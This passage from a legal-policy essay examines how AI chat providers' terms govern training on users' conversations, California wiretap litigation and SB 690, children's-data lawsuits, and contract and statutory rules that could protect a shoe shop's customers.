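Most of these distinctions make no difference under the capability test, but they still matter for consent, because a customer who agreed to let engineers use conversations to fix the assistant did not agree to let the provider sell them.

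### What the main providers' terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. It concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, because its written policies did not mention training and the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot. Business customers usually had better terms. The researchers call this a "two-tiered system," in which paying organizations get privacy by default and consumers have to opt out, if they can.

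The companies' pages still show this division. OpenAI describes its consumer settings in *Data controls in ChatGPT* and its business rules in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic has two pages called *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumers and one for businesses, and explains how long it stores business data in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Google covers consumers in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and organizations on a separate page for Google Workspace, its office software.

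| Account | Does the company train on chats by default? | How the customer changes that | Usual storage period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 30 days for temporary chats |
| OpenAI API | No | Opt in to sharing data | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | The user makes a choice, which King and colleagues count as a default | Change the setting in Privacy Settings | 30 days, or up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
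| Anthropic API | No | Opt in, or send feedback | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini Apps | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default; 72 hours when the setting is off |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | No | Give Google permission | 90 days to indefinite, as the administrator decides |

Anthropic's consumer terms changed the most around the time of the study. Until then, the company had trained on consumer chats only if a user opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it gave existing users until October 8 to choose in a pop-up window whether to allow training, and said they would have to choose to continue after that date. A forced choice is better evidence of consent than a default that users don't notice, though users in a hurry do not always read pop-ups.

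King and colleagues wrote in one place that Google offered no clear way to opt out, but recorded in a table that it did. Google now explains clearly how to use the Keep Activity setting. Microsoft lets consumer Copilot users opt out of training at any time, and its privacy FAQ gives a default storage period of 18 months.

### What an opt-out leaves out

Feedback is the most common exception. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's ID. When Keep Activity is off, a user who sends Google feedback also sends the last 24 hours of chats. Reviewers may read them, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. Under its business terms, however, Google does not use Workspace feedback to train the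 generative models behind that service.

Flagged chats are another exception. Anthropic may use them to improve how it detects violations, including by training models for its safeguards team. A scam classifier is less troubling than a general chatbot, but it is still the provider's product, and it protects the provider's other customers. OpenAI has a narrower exception for Daybreak Blue, a program that gives approved users access for sensitive security work. It may use content from those sessions to improve its models regardless of the user's setting.

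Some uses of user data have a separate setting, and some have no setting at all. Turning off training for ChatGPT does not change the setting that covers the wider coding environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Google acknowledges that its activity settings do not stop it from anonymizing chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

A developer can also end up with the wrong terms by not paying. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google did not use paid customers' prompts to improve its products, but it could use unpaid customers' prompts, and human reviewers could read them. Google told developers not to send personal information through the unpaid service. Customers in most of Europe got the paid terms whether or not they paid. A later version of the terms still said that Google would not use paid customers' prompts to improve its products.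 If the shoe shop's developer built the assistant on a free quota and nobody turned on billing, Google could have received customers' questions on terms that the shop would not have accepted.

### What removing names does and does not do

In 2023, OpenAI told users in its *User Content Opt Out Request* that it removed "any personally identifiable information" from the data it intended to use to improve its models. It now makes a weaker but more believable promise to "take steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data.

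Software can find most names, phone numbers and email addresses, but it is much worse at recognizing when other details reveal who someone is. Suppose a customer writes that she delivers the mail in a small town, that diabetes has damaged her feet, and that she needs wider boots before her daughter's wedding on Saturday. Her message contains no direct identifier, but many people in town could tell who wrote it. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from chats that Meta's contract workers had reviewed.

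Removing names does little to help a provider accused of wiretapping, because section 631 protects the contents of a message whether or not anyone knows who sent it. The provider has also usually read the message before it removes the name. Removal may help more in a dispute over standing, such as Popa's suit against Microsoft, where software had masked part of her address.

A model can also repeat its training text word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to print passages from its training data instead, some of which contained people's contact details. For about $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct passages. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and made it reproduce entire books almost verbatim.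 Companies train their chatbots not to recite private data, but these experiments show that such training can fail when someone tries hard enough.

These results do not show that a stranger could extract the question about the boots. Popular books and web pages appear many times in training data, while most chats appear once. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. That is mostly reassuring for customers, but some chat text is repeated. The shop's software resends earlier messages, so the customer's first message may appear five times in the log of a five-message conversation. The shop's own instructions appear in every request from every customer. Unless the provider removes duplicates before training, the model is most likely to leak those instructions,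 including the shop's returns policy.

### When a company's own words become evidence

The complaint against Otter shows that plaintiffs can use a vendor's description of its training to support wiretap claims. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Otter trains its speech recognition and other AI models on recordings and transcripts, and that it uses voiceprints to recognize speakers from one meeting to the next. Judge Lee let the wiretap claims proceed.

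The plaintiffs also argue that training allows Otter to keep conversations indefinitely. Its privacy policy allowed it to keep data as long as necessary for the policy's purposes, and a separate passage listed training Otter's AI among those purposes. Training has no obvious end, and the plaintiffs say a user would have to connect these two distant passages to learn that Otter could keep the conversations indefinitely.

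Otter's policy also told its customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties." This wording is awkward for Otter, which says it is not the third party in the meeting, but it doesn't prove anything about Otter's legal status. The more serious complaint is that few participants would ever see the policy.

A statement about training on conversations can be harmless for one product and damaging for another. OpenAI tells the public that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it. Those people are writing to OpenAI, so the training does not make OpenAI an eavesdropper. A customer suing over a shop's assistant built on OpenAI's API might quote that statement, but OpenAI could point to the next part of the page, which says that it does not train on API data by default. A company that describes each product separately can answer this way.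 ConverseNow had a harder time because its broad statements about learning from calls described the product that took Taylor's order.

A promise not to train on customer data "by default" or "without permission" still leaves room for training. Google, for example, promises Workspace customers that it will not train on their data without their "prior permission or instruction." After *Ambriz*, a plaintiff could cite such a condition as evidence that the provider is capable of using the data, so a flat ban on training would be safer for the shoe shop.

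Claims for unfair competition and invasion of privacy depend on what a reasonable person would expect. ZwillGen thinks this may make them harder for vendors to defeat early in a case than wiretap claims. A provider that shows it is not a third party could still face those claims if its marketing and privacy policy describe different practices.

### The suit over children's ChatGPT data

On October 13, 2026, a Hawaii mother of children aged 12 and 16 sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*. According to Law360, she alleges that OpenAI took highly sensitive data from millions of children without valid consent and trained its models on it.

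She argues that the children could not agree to OpenAI's terms. Her theory has little to do with eavesdropping, since the children were writing to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains that she relies on two California statutes. Under one, a minor's statement that a parent has consented does not count as consent. Under the other, section 6701 of the Family Code, minors cannot make contracts about personal property outside their "immediate possession or control." She contends that OpenAI's terms, including the arbitration clause, are therefore void for anyone under 18 who clicked "Continue," whatever age the child typed.

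Whether section 6701 applies to a chat is debatable. A child has complete control of a message while typing it, so OpenAI could argue that the contract concerns words that were in the child's possession when the child agreed. The mother can reply that the terms matter mostly for what happens afterwards, when the words are on OpenAI's servers and out of the child's control.

The proposed remedy is more ambitious. She wants restitution and "an equity stake in OpenAI, or the cash value thereof," and suggests dividing any award among the children in proportion to the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) each contributed. Her lawyers compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and owes the grapes' owner the value of the wine. The comparison explains why she wants more than the price of some chat logs, but tokens are a poor measure of each child's share.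 A boy who pasted in a long novel for a book report would receive far more than a girl who described an eating disorder in two sentences.

The next day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent and did not take appropriate steps to find out which users were children.

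King and colleagues found that four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training. Anthropic barred users under 18 but did not verify ages, and Microsoft said it did not train Copilot on data from users it knew to be under 18. OpenAI now lets parents manage the training setting on a teenager's account, but only if that account is linked to their own.

The suit could matter to the shoe shop even though the shop has no terms like OpenAI's, because some of its 10,000 users are surely teenagers. Agreeing to let someone read a message differs from making a contract, so a teenager's click on "Start chat" might count as consent even if the mother wins. But a shop that sells children's shoes would be unwise to rely on that.

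### Changing the terms later

A provider that has promised not to train on conversations may want to reverse that promise as its stored conversations grow more valuable. In a February 2024 blog post, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts to use consumers' data for AI training and discloses this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms. The post is not a binding rule, but the FTC had already brought a case on similar grounds. In 2004, it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, with applying a looser privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one.

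In its 2025 change, Anthropic avoided the most obvious version of this problem by showing users a notice and applying the new terms only to new or resumed chats. But a user who reopens an old conversation to add one question may bring the earlier messages under the new terms too.

The FTC's warning also applies to the shop. If the shop's website promises customers that nobody will train on their chats, and the shop later signs a contract that allows training, it has broken that promise even if the provider has done nothing wrong.

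The penalty can include having to delete the model. King and colleagues report that the FTC had made three companies that trained AI systems on personal information delete both the data and the algorithms. As of their study, the FTC had not done this to a large language model developer.

### Clauses a deployer should demand

The shop's lawyer should begin with permitted uses, because a list of forbidden ones always leaves something out. For example:

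> The provider may use conversations, and anything it derives from them, only to answer the shop's customers, fix faults in the shop's assistant and check for misuse. It may not use them to train, tune or evaluate a model or classifier that serves anyone else, even after removing names. It may not sell them, or share them except with the subcontractors listed in this contract.

A large provider may refuse to give up flagged chats because it wants to train its classifiers on real attacks. The shop can then allow that one use and add it to the notice customers see before the chat starts. It should not accept "improving our services" as a description of the use, because a plaintiff can argue that the phrase covers almost anything.

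The contract should say that the provider cannot change these terms by posting a new version online. It should cover feedback and require deletion from training and evaluation sets as well as ordinary logs. If the shop rents its chat window from a vendor that uses another company's model, the vendor must show that it has obtained the same promises from that company. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires further terms if the shop wants the provider to count as a service provider.

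### Settings, and how to check them

The contract may give the shop a choice, and someone may already have made the wrong one in the account settings. Whoever runs the shop's account should confirm that it has not opted in to data sharing, that billing is active if the terms depend on it, and that the storage period matches the contract. Anthropic sets retention separately for each workspace in its developer console, so each workspace needs to be checked.

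Anthropic explains that the owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can use the "Rate chats" setting to stop employees from sending feedback, such as a thumbs-up. If the shop has put its own rating buttons in the chat window, its developer should check whether a click sends the conversation to the provider.

Chats can also end up in training through the shop's staff. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a personal ChatGPT account to get help with a reply, the complaint is then covered by consumer terms instead of business terms, and training is on unless the employee turned it off. A short rule about which accounts staff may use will probably protect customers more than adding to the contract would.

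A setting records the provider's promise but doesn't prove that the provider keeps it. The shop should save dated copies of the terms and screenshots of its settings, since help pages change without much warning. It can also ask the provider for audit reports and a written answer from someone who knows the training process. Google points to independent audits and certifications, which are useful evidence of general controls, but the shop should check whether the auditor tested the ban on training or only the security of the servers.

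The shop could also plant a made-up sentence in a few test chats and later try to get the provider's newer models to complete it. If a model does, that is strong evidence that the provider trained on the shop's chats, but a failure shows very little because models rarely reproduce a sentence they saw only a few times.

### Chats the provider has already used

Switching training off mostly affects the future. OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations. Anthropic tells consumers that it also stops using their earlier chats for future training, but that those chats remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. A provider cannot simply delete a chat from a finished model, and the surest remedy, training a new model without the chats, may cost more than the shop's business is worth.

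If the shop finds that its provider has trained on chats without permission, it should first change the setting or turn the assistant off so that no new chats are used. It should then ask which conversations the provider used, over what dates, and in which models, evaluations and classifiers. Before the shop demands deletion, its lawyer should arrange to preserve a copy of the relevant records, because a customer may already be preparing to sue and the records could show that her chat was not used.

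After that, the shop can require the provider to remove the chats from its stored training and evaluation data, keep them out of future models and confirm this in writing. It can also reasonably demand that the provider retire a model that only the shop uses. A regulator might be able to get a model that serves millions of people retired, but the shop almost certainly won't.

The shop will also want to correct its notice for later conversations. For the earlier ones, it should work out how many Californians used the assistant during the training and which of them can still sue within CIPA's one-year limit.

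## Rules that courts and legislatures could adopt

The shoe shop has to prepare for two tests because neither California's Legislature nor an appellate court has chosen between them. Legislators spent two years on SB 690, a bill that could have made the choice unnecessary, but the version they passed left the wiretap provision unchanged.

### From a commercial exemption to pen registers

Senator Anna Caballero introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 690* (2025) in February as a minor amendment to a law about a memorial for peace officers. A month later she replaced the text with a proposal to exempt "a commercial business purpose" from sections 631, 632 and 632.7.

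As defined, that phrase covered processing personal information for a "business purpose" under the California Consumer Privacy Act, such as security, customer service or internal research. It also covered processing that consumers had a right to opt out of. Consumers can opt out of the sale of their information, so a company could have secretly recorded a call, sold the recording and claimed the exemption. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 690 (2026) points out that people can hardly use their right to opt out if nobody clearly tells them what is happening.

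The Senate passed the bill 35–0, but Caballero paused it in the Assembly in 2025, citing opposition from privacy advocates and attorneys' groups, according to JD Supra's *CIPA Reform in 2026*. When the bill came back in 2026, the committee's analysis called the exemption "too blunt." The exemption covered criminal as well as civil liability and applied to recordings of any conversation, not just to activity on websites. At a hearing on July 1, Caballero agreed to limit the bill to pen registers.

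A pen register originally recorded the numbers dialed from a telephone, but not what anyone said. A trap and trace device does the same for incoming calls. California restricted both in 2015, mainly to guide police and judges. Plaintiffs later argued that website software is a pen register if it sends an outside company a visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. Most federal judges in California have accepted that argument, while most state trial judges have rejected it. The bill's sponsor counted about 600 suits under CIPA in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later.

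Sources disagree about how many of the suits depend on this theory. National Law Review's *SENATE BILL 690 AMENDED* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority were brought under sections 631 and 632, but the committee's analysis found that most were pen register claims. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports testimony that pen register claims made up about two-thirds of active privacy litigation.

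Both chambers passed the narrowed bill on August 28 without a vote against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. From January 1, 2027, only the Attorney General can sue a private company over pen registers on websites and apps. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026) explains that the change will also apply to claims still pending in suits filed since January 1, 2025. The conduct is still illegal, but the sponsor told legislators that the Attorney General had never enforced CIPA against online activity.

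SB 690 did not change section 631 or 632, so the suits against SoundHound and Granola can continue. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report that plaintiffs' firms are already moving to section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act. SB 690, which businesses promoted as relief, may therefore lead to more wiretap claims against AI providers.

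### The governor's letter

Newsom wrote in his signing letter that CIPA contains other old provisions "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants" (quoted in WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law*, 2026). According to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*, he urged legislators to extend the ban on private suits to more website tracking claims. Pan and colleagues think he clearly meant section 631.

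Extending the ban would leave the question of whether a provider is a third party to the Attorney General, who might never bring a case that settles it.

No bill to rewrite section 631 was pending in early December 2026. The old legislative session ended on November 30, and the new one begins on December 7. Newsom leaves office in January, so any new bill will go to his successor.

### Who wanted the bill, and who gained

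Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family runs a small solar installation company, told CalMatters (2026) that she was "completely blindsided" by a suit for more than $35,000 over the company's website. Such stories were the business groups' best argument. The sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, also told legislators that lawyers' fees averaged over $2 million in 64 health care class actions under CIPA, while the average class member received $17.67. These figures suggest that the suits did little to compensate users, though they come from an advocate, and small payments don't prove that the claims were bad.

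The alliance argued that the consumer privacy act should govern ordinary online business instead of CIPA. That would leave a gap, since the act does not cover most of the smallest companies. Newsom also vetoed AB 1542, which would have barred businesses from selling sensitive personal information to third parties or sharing it with them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). His veto makes the act a weaker substitute for CIPA than it might have been.

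CalMatters reported in September that Meta, Amazon, Google and X had backed the bill. Andrew Kingman, a lawyer and lobbyist who created the alliance in 2024, is also general counsel to an industry group whose backers include Meta, Amazon and Google. The alliance spent more than $234,000 on the bill in two quarters of 2026 and recruited small business owners to testify. Matt Schwartz, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said that large technology companies use smaller organizations as "the mouthpiece" because their own brands might be too toxic. Kingman declined to comment on the record about whether the alliance is a proxy for large technology companies.

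The technology companies still got much less than the 2025 text would have given them. Some opponents feared that SB 690 would undermine the *Flo Health* verdict against Meta, but the jury decided that case under section 632. Companies facing pen register suits benefit most clearly. They include small businesses and news publishers, but also data brokers and advertising companies.

Privacy advocates disagreed about the narrowed bill. UltraViolet and the Tech Oversight Project dropped their opposition. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still disliked taking away anyone's right to sue and worried that larger rollbacks would follow. She has reason to worry, because Kingman's coalition plans to seek changes to the wiretapping provisions and Caballero's office expects the Legislature to return to the subject.

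Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, and a coalition of advocacy groups had opposed the broad version. The coalition warned that companies could spy on people to train AI. But at the July hearing, both opponents and supporters agreed that the Legislature had to stop abusive suits, according to Law Firm Alliance's *SB 690 Moves Forward Amid Surge in California CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* (2026).

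Judges have asked the Legislature to do more than it has. Judge Chhabria wanted legislators to start over, and Judge Bybee thought that they, not the courts, should update section 631. According to the committee's analysis, the section does need targeted changes, though less urgently than the pen register law did.

### Testing five rules on five providers

Courts could adopt the capability test or the extension test, which depends on actual use. They could also adopt a contract rule, under which a provider that can use conversations counts as a third party unless a binding contract forbids that use. The Legislature could revive the commercial exemption or write a purpose rule that lets a provider process conversations to answer the user, keep the service secure and check for danger, but requires the user's consent for training.

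Suppose five different providers supply assistants to five shoe shops. Each reads customers' messages in transit with the shop's consent but not the customer's.

| What the provider does | Capability | Actual use | Contract rule | Commercial exemption | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes each chat after answering | Probably not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
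| Stores logs only so that the shop can look up old chats, under a contract that forbids other uses | Probably liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Checks chats for misuse under its own policy, with employees reading the flagged ones | Liable | Arguable | Probably liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Trains its general model on chats unless the shop opts out | Liable | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
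| Pays contractors to read chats and grade the answers, so that it can improve its model | Liable | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable | Liable, if the rule covers more than training |

The capability test treats a provider that stores old chats for the shop much like one that trains on them. The only safe course for the provider that stores chats is to delete everything, including records the shop may need to resolve a refund dispute. The extension test distinguishes between the two providers but leaves it unclear whether safety monitoring makes a provider a third party.

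### What a contract rule would need

Unlike Judge Lin's ruling in *Ambriz*, a contract rule would reward a provider for making a serious promise. The shop could also learn its legal position by reading the contract. But the shop and the provider both benefit from the promise and can change it whenever they like. The rule would protect customers only if the provider had to publish the promise and customers could enforce it. Contract law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a promise made for their benefit, but companies often write their contracts to prevent that.

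The rule also handles safety monitoring badly. A provider that checks chats under its own policy will reserve the right in its contract to read them, so the contract leaves it able to use them for its own purposes. Legislators could fix this by listing the uses that a contract may allow, but they would then be writing most of a purpose rule.

### What the commercial exemption would excuse

All five providers would probably escape liability under the 2025 text. The consumer privacy act's list of business purposes includes storage, customer service, security and "internal research for technological development and demonstration." A provider could cite the last of these to defend training its model or grading its answers.

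A customer could reply that the act also requires each use to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a purpose that fits the context in which the company collected the information. That is a decent argument against training a general model on questions about boots. But a judge would have little guidance in deciding what is proportionate, and the provider could rely on the second part of the definition if customers had a right to opt out. An exemption this broad solves the problem of abusive suits, but it also excuses the conduct that most users would object to.

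### Writing a purpose rule

A purpose rule could read like this:

> A company that processes a conversation for one of the parties may use it to provide the service that party requested, to keep the service working and secure, and to detect serious harm. It needs every party's consent to use the conversation for anything else, including training, testing or improving a product for others. This rule applies whether the company receives the words before or after they reach the other party.

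The last sentence would end the dispute in cases like *Eating Recovery Center* over timing differences of a fraction of a second. Customers care what the provider does with their questions, not whether the shop's server received them first.

The phrase "serious harm" would cause more trouble. A provider could describe almost any analysis as a safety measure, then use the flagged chats to build a classifier that it sells. The law should forbid providers from reusing chats collected for safety checks without users' consent, and set a deadline for deleting them. It should also specify whether employees may read random samples, as the shoe shop's provider does. A ban on all sampling might go too far, but legislators could reasonably limit it to a small share of chats and require the provider to remove names first.

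Contractors need no separate rule. A contractor who reads a flagged threat is doing safety work, and one who grades answers about returns is helping to develop a product. The provider should be responsible for both. A law that required consent only for "training" would not cover the grading.

The law would also need an emergency provision, because section 631 bars a third party from disclosing what it learned. Legislators could copy the federal exception for good-faith disclosures about danger of death or serious injury.

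Supporters of SB 690 fairly object to any rule based on consent because people tired of notices will click "I agree" to anything. A purpose rule would reduce the number of notices, since a shop would not need one under section 631 if its AI provider used conversations only to answer customers and check for danger. The rule should also bar the shop from refusing to answer customers who decline to have their conversations used for training.

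A court could reach some of these results by treating ordinary safety checks as part of the service under the extension test, but it could not add deletion dates or an emergency exception to a statute that has neither.

### How a user could prove a breach

A customer can prove much of a capability case from outside the company. If the provider states on its help page that it stores readable chats for 30 days, that statement is her main evidence. Proving actual use is much harder. The users who sued over Gemini, for example, could not specify what Google had accessed.

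The contract rule would only postpone that difficulty. If the provider produced a contract forbidding other uses, the customer would have to prove that the provider broke it. Under the commercial exemption, the provider would have to show that the exemption applied, but it could usually name an ordinary business reason.

A purpose rule has the same weakness as the extension test unless it changes who has to produce the evidence. The Legislature could require a customer to show only that the provider received her words and could keep them. The provider would then have to show what it did with them, using records of who opened stored chats and which data it used for training. It would be liable only if it had used her words without permission, but the court could presume that it had if it kept readable chats without such records.

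This rule would cost providers money and let some weak lawsuits continue longer. A provider that deletes every chat would have no record of the customer's question, so the law should let it rely on an independent audit of its system. The access records should not contain the conversations themselves, or the law would force providers to store the words it is meant to protect.

The Attorney General could demand the same records without waiting for a customer to become suspicious. But CalMatters describes that office as under-resourced, and legislative analysts doubt it has enough staff to police every website. Private suits would still be necessary, though the award need not be $5,000 per violation. The committee's analysis warns against requiring proof of harm, because harm often appears long after the violation. The Legislature could instead let judges reduce an award, as they can under the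 federal Wiretap Act, so that a shop with a badly worded notice would owe less per customer than a provider that secretly trained on customers' chats.
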